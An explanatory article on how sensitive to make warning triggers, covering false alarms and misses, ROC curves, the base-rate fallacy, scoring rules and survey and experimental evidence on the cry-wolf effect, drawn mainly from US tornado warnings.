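# False alarms, cry-wolf effects and how sensitive to make a trigger

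## Triggers and the two errors they can make

A trigger is a rule, fixed in advance, that calls for a stated action when a measured signal crosses a threshold. Stock exchanges halt trading when an index falls by a set percentage. A clinical trial's oversight committee may recommend stopping the trial once the difference between two patient groups passes a boundary written into the protocol. Bank supervisors, health agencies and military warning centres use similar rules, and some AI developers have recently promised extra safeguards once a model shows certain dangerous abilities. Fixing the rule early means people don't have to argue about whether to act when time is shortest.

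The threshold is the value of the signal at which the trigger fires. Somebody has to choose it, and the choice determines trigger sensitivity, which means how readily the trigger fires. Lowering the threshold for alarm makes a trigger more sensitive. (Medical writers use "sensitivity" for the share of sick patients whom a test picks out. To keep the two apart, that quantity goes by its other name below, the detection rate.)

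A trigger can make two errors. A false alarm occurs when the trigger fires but the event it guards against is not happening and does not follow. A miss occurs when the event happens and the trigger fires too late to help or not at all. Misses leave people unprotected, while each false alarm uses money and effort and may also weaken the response to later alarms (the cry-wolf effect). Deciding how sensitive to make a trigger therefore means deciding how many false alarms to accept for each miss avoided, which requires some way of counting both.

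### Counting the errors

*The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2015) gives a hypothetical example in which a scanner checks 10,100 pieces of air cargo, 100 of which contain explosives. Each piece falls into one of four categories, depending on whether the scanner sounded an alarm and whether the piece contained explosives.

| | Explosive present | No explosive | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
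| Alarm | 90 (hits) | 500 (false alarms) | 590 |
| No alarm | 10 (misses) | 9,500 (correct silences) | 9,510 |
| Total | 100 | 10,000 | 10,100 |

Four quantities come out of this table:

- The detection rate is the share of real events for which the trigger fired in time: 90 out of 100, or 90%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of non-events on which the trigger fired: 500 out of 10,000, or 5%.
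- The false-alarm ratio is the share of firings that were false alarms: 500 out of 590, or about 85%.
- The base rate is how often the event occurs among the occasions on which the trigger could fire: 100 out of 10,100, or about 1%.

The false-alarm rate and the false-alarm ratio have the same numerator and are easy to confuse. The rate divides false alarms by all harmless items, while the ratio divides them by all alarms. Forecasters abbreviate the ratio to FAR, but security engineers use the same letters for a rate. Someone who builds the scanner and tests it on known items sees that it finds nine bombs in ten and wrongly flags one harmless item in twenty. Someone who works beside it sees that more than five in six of its alarms are false. Cazares wrote the paper because these two people tend to reach opposite verdicts on the same scanner, even though both have calculated correctly. The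 absence of an alarm is very informative, since only 10 of the 9,510 items that passed without one held explosives.

### Why moving the threshold trades one error for the other

Errors happen because events and non-events can produce the same signal. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Better Decisions through Science*, illustrate this with glaucoma, an eye disease that tends to occur with high fluid pressure in the eye. In their hypothetical population, healthy eyes give pressure readings from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes give readings from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either group.

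The threshold is a vertical line across the two humps, and doctors diagnose glaucoma in everyone to the right of it. The share of the diseased hump to the right of the line is the detection rate, and the share of the healthy hump there is the false-alarm rate. Both rates rise as the line moves left and fall as it moves right. With the line at 20, doctors would catch 90% of glaucoma cases and wrongly diagnose 50% of healthy people. At 10, they would catch practically every case but wrongly diagnose even more healthy people. At 35, they would wrongly diagnose very few healthy people but miss more than half of the cases.

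*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) gives figures for mammograms. In its example, radiologists who call for further examination whenever they put the probability of breast cancer at 5% or more find 80% of cancers and flag 20% of women without cancer. Lowering the threshold to 2% might raise those figures to 95% and 50%. The second figure rises by only twice as many percentage points as the first, but it applies to far more women. If 1 woman in 100 had cancer, then among 10,000 women the change would find 15 more cancers and send 2,970 more healthy women for further tests, close to 200 for each additional cancer found.

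The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a trigger's detection rate against its false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The name comes from radar, because engineers first used these curves to judge how well Second World War radar sets distinguished enemy planes from random interference. The curve runs from the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that the trigger never fires and both rates are zero, to the top right, where the trigger always fires and both are 100%. A trigger that fired at random would trace the straight diagonal between those corners. Useful evidence bends the curve up towards the top left corner, where the trigger would detect every real event and raise no false alarms.

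The area under the curve is the usual measure of how good the evidence is. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen event gives a stronger signal than a randomly chosen non-event, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In the eye-pressure example, the area is 0.85. Choosing a threshold means picking a point on the curve, which doesn't change the area.

A simple model puts numbers on this. Let the signals from non-events follow a bell curve with an average of 0, and those from events an identical bell curve with an average of d, both with a standard deviation of 1. The separation d then measures how well the evidence tells the two apart. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve lying below x, a threshold at t gives

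false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(t)

detection rate = 1 − Φ(t − d)

| Separation d | Threshold t | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Area under curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 50% | 16% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 84% | 16% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 69% | 7% | 0.92 |

With the separation at 1, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.0 halves the false-alarm rate but increases the share of missed events from 31% to 50%. Doubling the separation makes it possible to reduce both errors at once, which moving the threshold alone cannot do. From the first row to the third, the false-alarm rate and the share of missed events both fall from 31% to 16%. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of lie-detector tests in US security screening, gives the general rule that greater accuracy reduces both kinds of error, while at any given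 accuracy, reducing one increases the other.

Better evidence can come from a better instrument or from combining several measurements. In one study that Swets and colleagues describe, general radiologists rated mammograms on a checklist, and a statistical formula turned the ratings into a probability of cancer. When the radiologists could see that probability, they became as accurate as specialists.

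The record of US tornado warnings shows both kinds of change. These warnings are a loose sort of trigger, because forecasters weigh radar data, reports from the ground and sometimes gut instinct, and no fixed number has to be crossed (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, 2015). In *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (2018), Brooks and Correia still treat the service as if it had a threshold for the weight of evidence, and use 31 years of warnings to infer where that threshold was. In the early 1990s, when new radars arrived, performance moved to a better curve. In the late 1990s it moved along a curve towards more warnings and more detections, and in 2012 it moved back. Forecasters warned of 70% of tornadoes in advance in 2011 but only about half from 2013 to 2016, with fewer false alarms and no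 visible change in the quality of the evidence.

Brooks and Correia connect the shift with calls for fewer false alarms after the deadly tornadoes of spring 2011, especially the one in Joplin, Missouri. This is an inference from the pattern of warnings, and the default length of a warning dropped from 45 to 30 minutes at the same time, which also reduced detections somewhat. In their model, cutting the false-alarm ratio by one percentage point should lower the detection rate by about two points when the service is performing near its pre-2012 level.

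Calculating a false-alarm rate requires a count of non-events, but there is no natural count of the occasions when a forecaster might have issued a tornado warning and rightly did not. Brooks and Correia therefore assume that a tenth of the situations forecasters seriously consider produce tornadoes, and they think a twentieth or a fifth unlikely. The false-alarm ratio, which the Weather Service officially reports, needs no such assumption because it involves only the warnings that were issued. Its weakness is that it depends heavily on how rare the event is.

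### Rare events and the false-alarm ratio

A trigger with a detection rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1% can still produce mostly false alarms when the event is rare. If the event occurs on 1 occasion in 10,000, a million occasions include 100 events, and the trigger catches 99 of them. It also fires on 1% of the 999,900 non-events, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Of the 10,098 alarms in all, 99 are true, or about 1 in 100.

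Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, presents the same sum as a medical test and derives it from Bayes' theorem, the rule for turning the probability of an alarm given an event into the probability of an event given an alarm. With b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate:

share of alarms that are true = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

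When b is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Most people guess that far more than 1% of alarms are true, because they focus on the 99% and ignore the base rate of 1 in 10,000. Psychologists call this the base-rate fallacy. Improving the detection rate hardly helps, since it is already close to 100%. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

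Axelsson was interested in software that watches computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a small office network that writes a million log entries a day, of which about 20 come from intruders. Even if the software caught every intrusion, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would leave a third of its alarms false. At 1 in 1,000 only about 2% of the alarms would be real, and by then, he expected, nobody would care when one went off. (Axelsson also shows how slippery the vocabulary is. Having defined the false-alarm rate as a share of non-events, he goes on to write of a 50% false-alarm rate among 100 alarms, which is a ratio.)

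The share of alarms that are correct depends on the setting, as an example from the National Research Council shows. Suppose a polygraph test has an area of 0.80 under its ROC curve, and examiners set the threshold to catch half of all liars. If they test criminal suspects of whom half are guilty, 81% of those who fail are lying. If they use the same test and threshold to screen employees of whom 1 in 1,000 is lying, the figure is 0.4%.

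For rare events, even a good trigger normally produces a high false-alarm ratio, so a high ratio alone does not show that somebody set the trigger badly. Cazares therefore advises programme managers not to dismiss a detection system just because its false-alarm ratio is high, if its detection and false-alarm rates are good. In the cargo example, staff would open five or six harmless crates for every bomb they found, which most people would consider worthwhile.

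The ratio of false alarms to true ones still matters. In another of the Council's examples, 20 of 10,000 employees are serious security violators. A threshold low enough to catch 16 of them also flags about 1,600 innocent colleagues, even though the example assumes a more accurate test than the Council thought polygraphs could be in the field. Each of those people may face an investigation or a stalled career. About 100 false alarms for each true one might be tolerable if checking took a minute. Judging a threshold therefore also requires knowing how much harm each kind of error does, which the ratio doesn't show.

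### Deciding what counts as a false alarm

All these figures depend on someone being able to sort the firings into hits and false alarms. With cargo, opening the crate is enough. Other fields need a scoring rule, and the choice of rule can change the figures considerably. The US National Weather Service, for example, counts a tornado warning as a false alarm if no tornado touched down inside the warned area while the warning was in force.

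Under that rule, a near miss can count as both errors. If a tornado touches down a mile outside the warned area, the warning is recorded as a false alarm, and unless another warning covered the spot, the tornado is also recorded as a miss, even though the forecaster largely saw the storm coming. Trainor and colleagues suspect that some residents are stricter still and discount any tornado outside their own community, even one that struck inside the warned area. The term "near miss" has no settled definition. Mackie, in *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note from University College London's Warning Research Centre, reserves it for an event that came without a warning and could have done harm but did not, and adds that the public often confuses near misses with false alarms.

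The same difficulty arises in deciding how close in time a warning and an event must be to count as a match. By Brooks and Correia's count, forecasters in 2016 warned of 50% of tornadoes before they formed and another 14% while they were already on the ground. The official detection rate included such late warnings until October 2007. As Brooks and Correia point out, a service that never warned anyone until the tornado had formed could score 100% on that definition. Any margin in space or time is partly arbitrary, and a generous one makes the trigger look better, so it is sensible to set the margin before the record begins and not change it.

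Sherburn, Nagele and Treadway (2024) observe in *Warning Performance Analytics through the Lens of a Tornado's Lifecycle* that the official tornado measures stay the same whatever the tornado's intensity. A warning followed by a brief, weak tornado counts as a full hit, and failing to warn of that tornado would have counted as a full miss. The fall in detection in the shift of 2012 was concentrated among the two weakest classes of tornado, which are also the most numerous, so the headline figure probably overstates the protection that people lost. A trigger meant to guard against serious harm needs a minimum severity in its definition of the event, though adding one will turn some past hits into false alarms.

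Alarms are harder to score when acting on them can prevent the event. Sheltering from a tornado does not stop it, so tornado warnings can still be checked against the weather record. But when a supervisor steps in at a shaky bank and the bank survives, the outcome doesn't show whether the alarm was false or the intervention worked. The cargo scanner suggests a partial remedy. If staff find a bomb and the plane lands safely, the alarm still counts as correct, because the event is defined as a bomb in the crate and not as an explosion. Where the dangerous condition can be inspected at the time of the alarm, the alarm should be scored on whether the condition was present. Where it cannot, the only way to judge the alarm is to compare it with similar cases in which nobody acted. Without such cases, the result should be recorded as "unknown", because counting every such alarm as false would penalize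 triggers that work, and counting every one as a success would hide all the false alarms.

Successful deterrence also worsens the ratio of false alarms to spies caught. The National Research Council allows that polygraph screening might be worth something even if it identified few spies or none, provided that it discouraged people from spying. If it discouraged nine out of ten would-be spies, the base rate would drop tenfold, and the screening would flag ten times as many innocent people for each spy it caught.

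Finally, an alarm can be reasonable on the evidence even though nothing follows it. Mackie compares it to fire insurance, which is not a wasted purchase just because the house never burns down. This seems right as a judgment of the person who raised the alarm. If the evidence pointed to a one-in-four chance of a tornado and a warning was worth giving at those odds, the forecaster made no mistake in the three cases out of four when none came. But the comparison would be useless as a scoring rule, since it could excuse every alarm. It is better to count these as false alarms, attach no blame to any single one, and check how often such alarms come true over the long run. Alarms given at one-in-four odds should come true about a quarter of the time. If they come true only a twentieth of the time, the evidence was weaker than the forecasters believed.

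Some members of the public think of a false alarm as someone's fault. Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues surveyed 804 people by telephone, within weeks of a tornado or tornado warning in their area, and asked them to describe a false alarm. The largest group, 41.1%, described a justified warning that did not come true, such as one for a funnel cloud that never touched down. Another 35.2% described a warning given without good cause, for reasons ranging from honest mistakes by storm spotters to outright lies. A further 6.8% described a malfunction or a siren test, neither of which enters the official count, and 2.3% said there is no such thing as a false alarm for tornadoes. The rest did not know or said too little to classify. Official scoring counts the two largest groups' examples alike as false alarms, but the people who gave them distinguished between warnings that were someone's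 fault and warnings that were not.

Residents' sense of how often false alarms happen also did not match the official record. On a scale from 1 ("never") to 10, 64.8% rated their frequency 1 or 2, although in most of the areas more than half of all warnings were officially false. The sample was far from ideal. Only 11% of the numbers called led to an interview, older people and women were over-represented, and most interviews followed a real tornado, which may have made warnings look better than usual. Still, nobody tells the public when a warning has failed to verify, so people must rely mostly on their own impressions. In a statistical model, the county's official false-alarm ratio did not predict how frequent people thought false alarms were, but trust in local forecasters did, with people who trusted them more reporting fewer false alarms.

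## Whether false alarms weaken the response to the next alarm

Shlomo Breznitz, a psychologist at the University of Haifa who studied stress, made the cry-wolf effect a subject of research with his book *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms* (1984). In laboratory experiments described in Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, he threatened people with painful shocks and then cancelled the shocks. Each cancellation reduced their trust in the warning system. A further claim is that people who trust a system less do less to protect themselves when it next sounds.

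By the 2000s, the conventional wisdom among US weather forecasters was that false alarms weaken the response to the next alarm, although *False alarms and close calls* (Barnes and colleagues, 2007) questioned this. At the time, the National Weather Service was aiming to cut its false-alarm ratio for tornado warnings from 76% to 70%.

For false alarms to cause harm by weakening the response to the next alarm, four things have to happen. People must notice that earlier alarms were false, trust the system less as a result, and do less at the next alarm, and doing less must lead to more harm. Any of these steps can fail. Someone may notice every false alarm and still trust the system, or distrust the siren and still go down to the basement because it takes no effort. Few studies cover all four steps, and some of the disagreement between studies comes from comparing results about different steps.

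### Noticing false alarms and losing trust

Outside the laboratory, people seem only vaguely aware of false alarms. In the telephone survey by Trainor and colleagues, a county's official false-alarm ratio did not predict its residents' impressions in the statistical model. Even the simple correlation between the two was 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found almost no correlation (about 0.01) between counties' official false alarm ratios and residents' impressions of how frequent false alarms were. They ran four online surveys in the summer of 2016 with 4,162 residents of 12 south-eastern US states, and used postcodes to match the answers with five years of local warnings. The official ratios averaged 87% to 88%. Residents in two of the surveys rated the frequency of false alarms on a scale from 0 to 100, and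 their average answer was 39.

The gap between 87 and 39 is probably less striking than it looks, because a person who answers 39 to a question about frequency may not mean that 39% of warnings are false. If respondents had been thinking of a ratio, those who gave high figures should also have rated tornado alerts as inaccurate, but the two ratings were practically unrelated. The official ratios were also imprecise. The average respondent's county had received fewer than 13 warnings in five years, so one tornado more or less would change its ratio by about eight points. About 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false. A modest relationship would be hard to detect with ratios this noisy and this close to 100%.

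Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, matched a large regional survey with the Weather Service's archives. They concluded that people's sense of their warning system's accuracy depends partly on its actual record, along with their own knowledge and background. False alarms could therefore weaken the response to later warnings by making the system seem less accurate, but the link between actual and perceived accuracy is loose.

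The next step has better support. Ripberger and colleagues found that people who thought the warning system made more errors trusted the Weather Service less, and that those with less trust were less likely to say they would take protective action in response to a hypothetical warning. But Trainor and colleagues point out that trust may come first, since someone who already likes the local forecaster may not count the failures. Their data partly avoid this problem because they include the official false alarm ratio, which a resident's attitude cannot alter. Trust in local weather providers was slightly lower where that ratio was higher, with a correlation of −0.12. This is a sign of lost credibility, but the ratio accounts for only about 1.5% of the variation in trust.

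The effect may be mild partly because a tornado that fails to arrive is good news. Lim and colleagues asked respondents how they felt during a tornado warning and after one turned out to be false. On a five-point scale, relief was 1.6 points higher after the false alarm, gratitude was 1.4 points higher, fear was 1.2 points lower, and anger was no different.

### Acting less at the next alarm

The two surveys that compared official false-alarm ratios with what people said they had done reached different results. Trainor and colleagues found less protective action in counties with higher ratios, while Lim and colleagues found no relationship. The table shows both results as the change in the odds of acting when a county's false-alarm ratio is ten percentage points higher. (The odds are the chance of acting divided by the chance of not acting.) The 95% intervals are calculated from the published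 standard errors and p-values.

| Survey | Action | Change in odds | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trainor and colleagues | Any protective action | −18% | −29% to −6% |
| Trainor and colleagues | Sheltering, compared with doing nothing | −39% | −52% to −22% |
| Lim and colleagues, surveys 1 and 2 | Any protective action | +6% | −3% to +15% |
| Lim and colleagues, surveys 3 and 4 | Any protective action | +3% | −6% to +13% |

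An 18% fall in the odds of taking some action would lower a 50% chance to 45%. For someone equally likely to shelter or do nothing, a 39% fall in the odds would lower the chance of sheltering from 50% to 38%. The intervals from Lim and colleagues exclude an 18% fall, so the disagreement isn't just because one survey was too small to detect the effect.

There are several reasons to be careful with the larger estimates. Trainor and colleagues covered only 17 weather events, which gave them at most 17 county ratios to compare, so anything else unusual about a few of those counties could produce a pattern. The events ranged from warnings with no tornado to some of the most violent tornadoes, and the statistical model had no term for severity. The county ratio also included the year of the event itself, so a false alarm raised the ratio for its own county, and people who looked out at an unthreatening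 sky had less reason to take cover. Trainor and colleagues believed theirs was the first direct quantitative evidence linking false-alarm ratios to protective behaviour, and they urged significant caution in interpreting it.

A county's official false-alarm ratio predicted what people did, but their own impression of how frequent false alarms were did not. This is odd, because if the cry-wolf account is right, the effect should pass through that impression. Residents may sense how reliable a system is without being able to report it, which would fit with the slight loss of trust. The ratio may instead stand in for some other difference between places, and the survey's 17 events are too few to distinguish the two explanations.

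The null result has weaknesses too. Lim and colleagues asked people to recall a past tornado, whereas Trainor and colleagues telephoned within about a month of the event. The respondents came from a commercial panel, and almost all of them lived where false alarms were already the norm, so the surveys provide little evidence about what happens when a reliable system becomes unreliable. On balance, the two surveys are compatible with a small effect or none, and give only weak support to a large one.

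People's impressions of how often false alarms happen are an even less reliable guide to their behaviour than the official record. In surveys by Lim and colleagues, people who thought false alarms were more frequent were more likely to have acted, with the odds rising by about 8% for every ten points on the scale. Lim and colleagues note that Jauernic and van den Broeke found the reverse in 2017. A survey taken at one moment cannot show whether the belief or the behaviour came first. People who shelter at every warning have good reason to remember the times when nothing came, and this alone could make them report more false alarms.

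Most people say a false alarm would not stop them from listening to later warnings. After a false alarm, 57.9% of respondents said they would be more likely to heed future warnings and follow directions, while 38.3% said they would second-guess them. As a reason for not having acted in the past, respondents cited the belief that the storm was no threat about three times as often as the belief that the alert was inaccurate. Respondents probably describe themselves too favorably. More worryingly, 55% said they would look for more information before deciding what to do, and checking takes time that a tornado warning may not leave.

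This kind of delay seems to have developed in Carnation, Washington, a town of about 2,000 people downstream of a 200-foot dam. In July 2020 a crew working on the dam's warning system accidentally set off the siren, which sounded for more than 40 minutes. Seven more false alarms followed over the next four years. One resident who had tried to flee the first time told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether the alarm was real. The mayor drove to the evacuation site at each alarm and found that nobody else was coming. But the manager of the town's senior centre said the false alarms had left her staff better prepared. These accounts are anecdotal, but they show that the same false alarms can prepare some people to evacuate and make others less likely to leave.

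### Whether more people are hurt

The most worrying evidence compares false-alarm ratios directly with deaths and injuries. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, analysed US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that an increase of one standard deviation in the local false-alarm ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more expected injuries. The result held when they calculated the ratio over different areas and periods. They also estimated that the fall in the national ratio over those years had reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

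Casualty counts have an advantage over surveys because they don't depend on people's memory or honesty. But they don't show what people did when the warning came, so, as Trainor and colleagues observe, they are only indirect evidence about behaviour. The main worry is that areas with many false alarms may be dangerous for other reasons. The Southeast, for example, has high false-alarm ratios. Most US tornado deaths also occur there, partly because so many people live in mobile homes. Simmons and Sutter controlled for differences such as the frequency and strength of tornadoes and the length of advance warning, but a regression can adjust only for measured differences. Storms that are hard to forecast might, for instance, produce both more false alarms and less useful warnings.

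A rough calculation can help test whether the casualty figures are plausible. Suppose that half of the people in a tornado's path take shelter and that shelter protects them completely, so deaths are proportional to the share who stay exposed. For deaths to rise by 12%, the share taking shelter would have to fall from 50% to 44%. For a 29% rise, it would have to fall to about 35%. If shelter only halved the risk of dying, the same rises in deaths would require sheltering to fall to 32% and 6%. The lower end of the casualty estimate therefore implies a large but believable change in behaviour, similar to what Trainor and colleagues found. The upper end is hard to believe unless shelter is very effective, which suggests that some of the extra deaths have another cause.

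### Experiments that control who hears the false alarms

When a researcher randomly assigns who gets unreliable warnings, regional differences cannot explain the result. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn ran such an experiment at the University of Washington with 354 psychology students, as Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports. Each student played a company contracted to keep a town's roads free of ice. Salting cost $1,000 a day, and failing to salt before a freeze brought a $5,000 penalty. Some students received advice on whether to salt, based on whether the probability of freezing was above a threshold.

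At the normal setting, the advice was to salt on 45 occasions, and 29 of these (64%) were false alarms. A more sensitive setting gave the same advice on 56 occasions, and 38 (68%) were false alarms. Students who received the more sensitive advice followed it less often, trusted it less and earned less. LeClerc and Joslyn called the effect moderate.

Compliance may have dropped because people keep count of false alarms more readily than they calculate ratios. The ratio changed by only four points, but the number of false alarms rose by almost a third. If both groups faced the same weather, the sensitive setting produced 11 more recommendations to salt and caught two more freezes. Acting on all 11 would have cost $11,000 and avoided $10,000 in penalties. The extra alarms would have nearly broken even with full compliance, so even a modest loss of compliance was enough to make the sensitive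 setting clearly worse.

Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, ran a larger experiment online with 2,000 UK residents. In each of ten imaginary seasons, participants had 500 points, worth £5, and would lose them all if the season was extreme and they had no protection. They saw the forecast probability of an extreme season, with a warning if it was 60% or more, and named the most they would pay for protection. At the end, the computer picked one season for payment, drew a price at random, and sold protection to anyone who had offered at least that much. Under this rule, people do best by naming the amount that protection is worth to them.

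One group saw accurate forecasts for the first nine seasons, and about 25% of its warnings were false alarms. Another group saw exaggerated forecasts. When the true risk was between 15% and 40%, the screen showed this group a warning and a figure between 60% and 85%, so about 58% of its warnings were false alarms. In the tenth season everyone saw accurate forecasts, so any remaining difference between the groups came from past experience.

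The cry-wolf effect appeared, but it was small. When warned in the tenth season, people used to accurate forecasts offered an average of 330 points, and those used to false alarms offered 305, a drop of 8%, or 0.2 standard deviations, after the false-alarm ratio had more than doubled. False alarms from the first three seasons reduced offers about as much as those from seasons seven to nine, and Hembach-Stunden and colleagues infer that lost trust does not come back. The experiment does show that a few accurate warnings do not immediately undo the effect of false alarms, but the whole session lasted about 14 minutes on average, which is too short to show that the loss of trust is permanent.

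This experiment also differed slightly from a test of a sensitive threshold because its forecasts exaggerated the risk, whereas a low-threshold warning can accurately describe the evidence as weak. The students in the road-salting game received advice that did not exaggerate the risk and still complied less. Together the experiments show that false alarms can cause a weaker response, which the surveys could not show. They tell us less about how much weaker the response would be in a real emergency, because participants stood to lose a few points or dollars, not their lives. Participants also learned the true outcome after every round, while the public often never learns that a tornado warning was false.

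### Alarms heard all day

The cry-wolf effect may have such a bad reputation in hospitals because staff get regular feedback on whether alarms are justified. A nurse in intensive care hears monitor alarms throughout a shift and can usually check the patient at once, so the nurse learns how reliable the alarms are. Each response also interrupts other work. In the surveys by Lim and colleagues, a typical county had only two or three tornado warnings a year, and residents had to guess how many were justified.

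In such settings, ignoring some alarms is close to a sensible policy. Lim and colleagues cite laboratory research by Bliss in which people responded to alarms in proportion to how likely they thought the danger was. Somebody who followed that rule and knew that only one alarm in ten was real would respond to about one in ten and miss most of the real emergencies. The rule also fits the milder findings about tornadoes, because people who overestimate the reliability of their warnings will respond more often than the official record justifies.

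Hospital staff call the problem alarm fatigue. Repeated false alarms in intensive care can wear nurses down enough to put patients at greater risk of accidents and death, according to Nautilus. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) treat it as established that false alarms cause cry-wolf behaviour in health care and in the monitoring of automated systems, but as still to be tested for air traffic controllers. The hospital experience gives good reason to expect a stronger effect where alarms are frequent and easy to check, but not a figure that would apply to another control room or ward. To get that figure, whoever runs the system would have to compare how often and how quickly staff respond on shifts with many false alarms and on shifts with few.

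Frequent alarms can also lead people to stop receiving alerts. US authorities sent emergency alerts to mobile phones more than 84,000 times in the system's first decade, and users can switch many of them off. Jeannette Sutton, who studies disaster warnings at the University at Albany, told Nautilus that too many alerts about missing people could lead someone to turn alerts off and then miss one for a deadly tornado. A survey of people who received a warning would not detect this effect, because it would exclude those who had opted out. The agency whose alerts led people to opt out may also be different from the agency whose warning they later miss.

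### Whether misses do as much damage

Raising a threshold to protect credibility also causes more misses, and the evidence suggests that these harm credibility too, which undermines the reason for raising it. Ripberger and colleagues found that perceived misses, like perceived false alarms, were associated with lower trust in the Weather Service and a weaker intended response to future warnings. Lim and colleagues report that reducing false alarms below the normal level in the road-salting experiment did not significantly increase compliance. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues interpret the same experiment as showing that compliance fell because the setting with fewer false alarms also missed more freezes.

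In their own experiment, however, missed warnings reduced people's trust in the forecasts but made them more cautious whether or not a warning came. A third group of participants saw forecasts that understated the risk, so extreme seasons often arrived without a warning. In the tenth season, this group offered 202 points for protection when no warning came, compared with 170 among people used to accurate forecasts, and 349 compared with 330 when a warning did come. False alarms did not change how much people offered when there was no warning, as people used to them also offered 170 points.

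A plausible explanation is that people who experience many false alarms come to trust warnings less, while people who experience many misses come to think the world is more dangerous than the forecaster admits. The second group would then discount reassurance and take warnings more seriously. In the experiment, both effects were small, though misses had a slightly larger effect (0.23 standard deviations when there was no warning) than false alarms (0.20 when there was one).

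The extra caution costs money. People who no longer take the absence of a warning as a sign of safety pay for protection in quiet seasons. After a warning, the group used to misses also adjusted its offers less to the stated probability, so it overspent when that probability was fairly low. The caution may not carry over outside the game, because participants could buy protection every season whether or not a warning came, while many real precautions are impossible without notice. The same difference may explain the conflict with the survey, since distrust after a miss can lead a person either to prepare more or to stop listening to warnings.

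### Giving a probability or an explanation

An alarm that is only an instruction to act seems to have been wrong whenever nothing follows. A single false alarm should do less damage to trust if the warning gave a 30% chance, because that allows for nothing happening. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, tested this with 240 students who played 100 rounds of a simple game. In each round, players could pay to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens or accept the risk. The probability of a loss varied between rounds but averaged 50%.

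In one version of the game, protection cost 75 tokens, and a player who knew only the average risk would do best never to buy it. A forecast worked as an alarm when it gave reason to buy. On those occasions, players bought protection 88% of the time if they saw the probability, 62% if they received only the advice to buy, and 82% if they received both. In another version, protection cost 25 tokens, so the sensible habit was to buy it every time, and the useful forecasts were those that gave reason not to. Players again followed the forecast more often when they saw the probability (94%) than when they received only advice (68%).

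Bare advice worked slightly better than a probability when the advice was to carry on as usual. In the version with expensive protection, players took the risk 86% of the time when advised to, and 81% of the time when a probability implied the same choice. The weakness of bare advice is thus specific to alarms, which require people to abandon what they would otherwise do. People who lose faith in a forecast tend to fall back on their habits, so they stop responding to alarms but still mostly do what an all-clear advises.

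Bolton and Katok also found that, with experience held constant, each earlier wrong forecast reduced the odds of following an alarm by about 5% among players who saw probabilities and about 9% among those who had only advice. Wrong forecasts included misses as well as false alarms, so this isn't a pure measure of the cry-wolf effect. Still, it suggests that showing probabilities reduces the effect of past errors without eliminating it.

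The other experiments support the same conclusion. LeClerc and Joslyn found that adding the probability of freezing improved compliance and decisions more than reducing false alarms did. In the online experiment, participants who had seen many false alarms still raised their offers when the stated probability rose, and by as much as people used to accurate forecasts did, even though many of the probabilities they had seen were false. The stated probability influenced their offers more than the history of false alarms did.

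Explaining how the advice works seems to help much less. In a second study with 118 students, Bolton and Katok told some players exactly how the advice followed from the cost of protection and the probability of a loss. These players followed it no more reliably than the others. As before, showing players the probability made a clear difference to how often they heeded an alarm, whether or not they had heard the explanation. Explaining the method apparently cannot replace showing the probability, perhaps because the explanation does not show whether a particular alarm is strong or marginal.

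These experiments did not test the effect of explaining a particular false alarm after it has happened. Such an explanation might help. The telephone survey found that many people distinguish a justified warning that did not come true from one that was somebody's fault, and an explanation could persuade them that an alarm was justified. But whether respondents thought of false alarms as justified did not predict whether they took protective action. Explanations are also of little help when the truth is embarrassing. In January 2018 Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent phones an alert about an incoming ballistic missile and took 38 minutes to correct it. In a follow-up survey that Nautilus describes, at least one person said he could never trust the agency again, while others said they would be more ready to take precautions next time. A prompt correction and a truthful explanation are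 still worth giving, but a designer can't assume that they will restore people's response to later alarms.

### The size of effect to assume

For public warnings that come a few times a year, estimates of the effect of false alarms range from zero to fairly large. The cleanest estimate comes from the online experiment, in which the false-alarm ratio rose by about 33 percentage points and spending after a warning fell by 8%, or 2% to 3% for each ten points. If the share of people who act falls in the same proportion as spending, a ten-point rise in the false-alarm ratio would reduce it from 50% to about 49%. Based on the surveys by Lim and colleagues, the share would stay at 50%, and based on the estimate from Trainor and colleagues for any protective action, it would fall to 45%.

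A designer can reasonably assume 49% and then check whether 50% or 45% would change the choice of threshold. If neither would, the uncertainty about the cry-wolf effect doesn't matter for that decision. Where failing to act is likely to be fatal, it is prudent to also try the more pessimistic estimate for sheltering, which would lower 50% to 38%. These figures are for a ten-point change in the ratio, so a small adjustment to a threshold will usually have a smaller effect.

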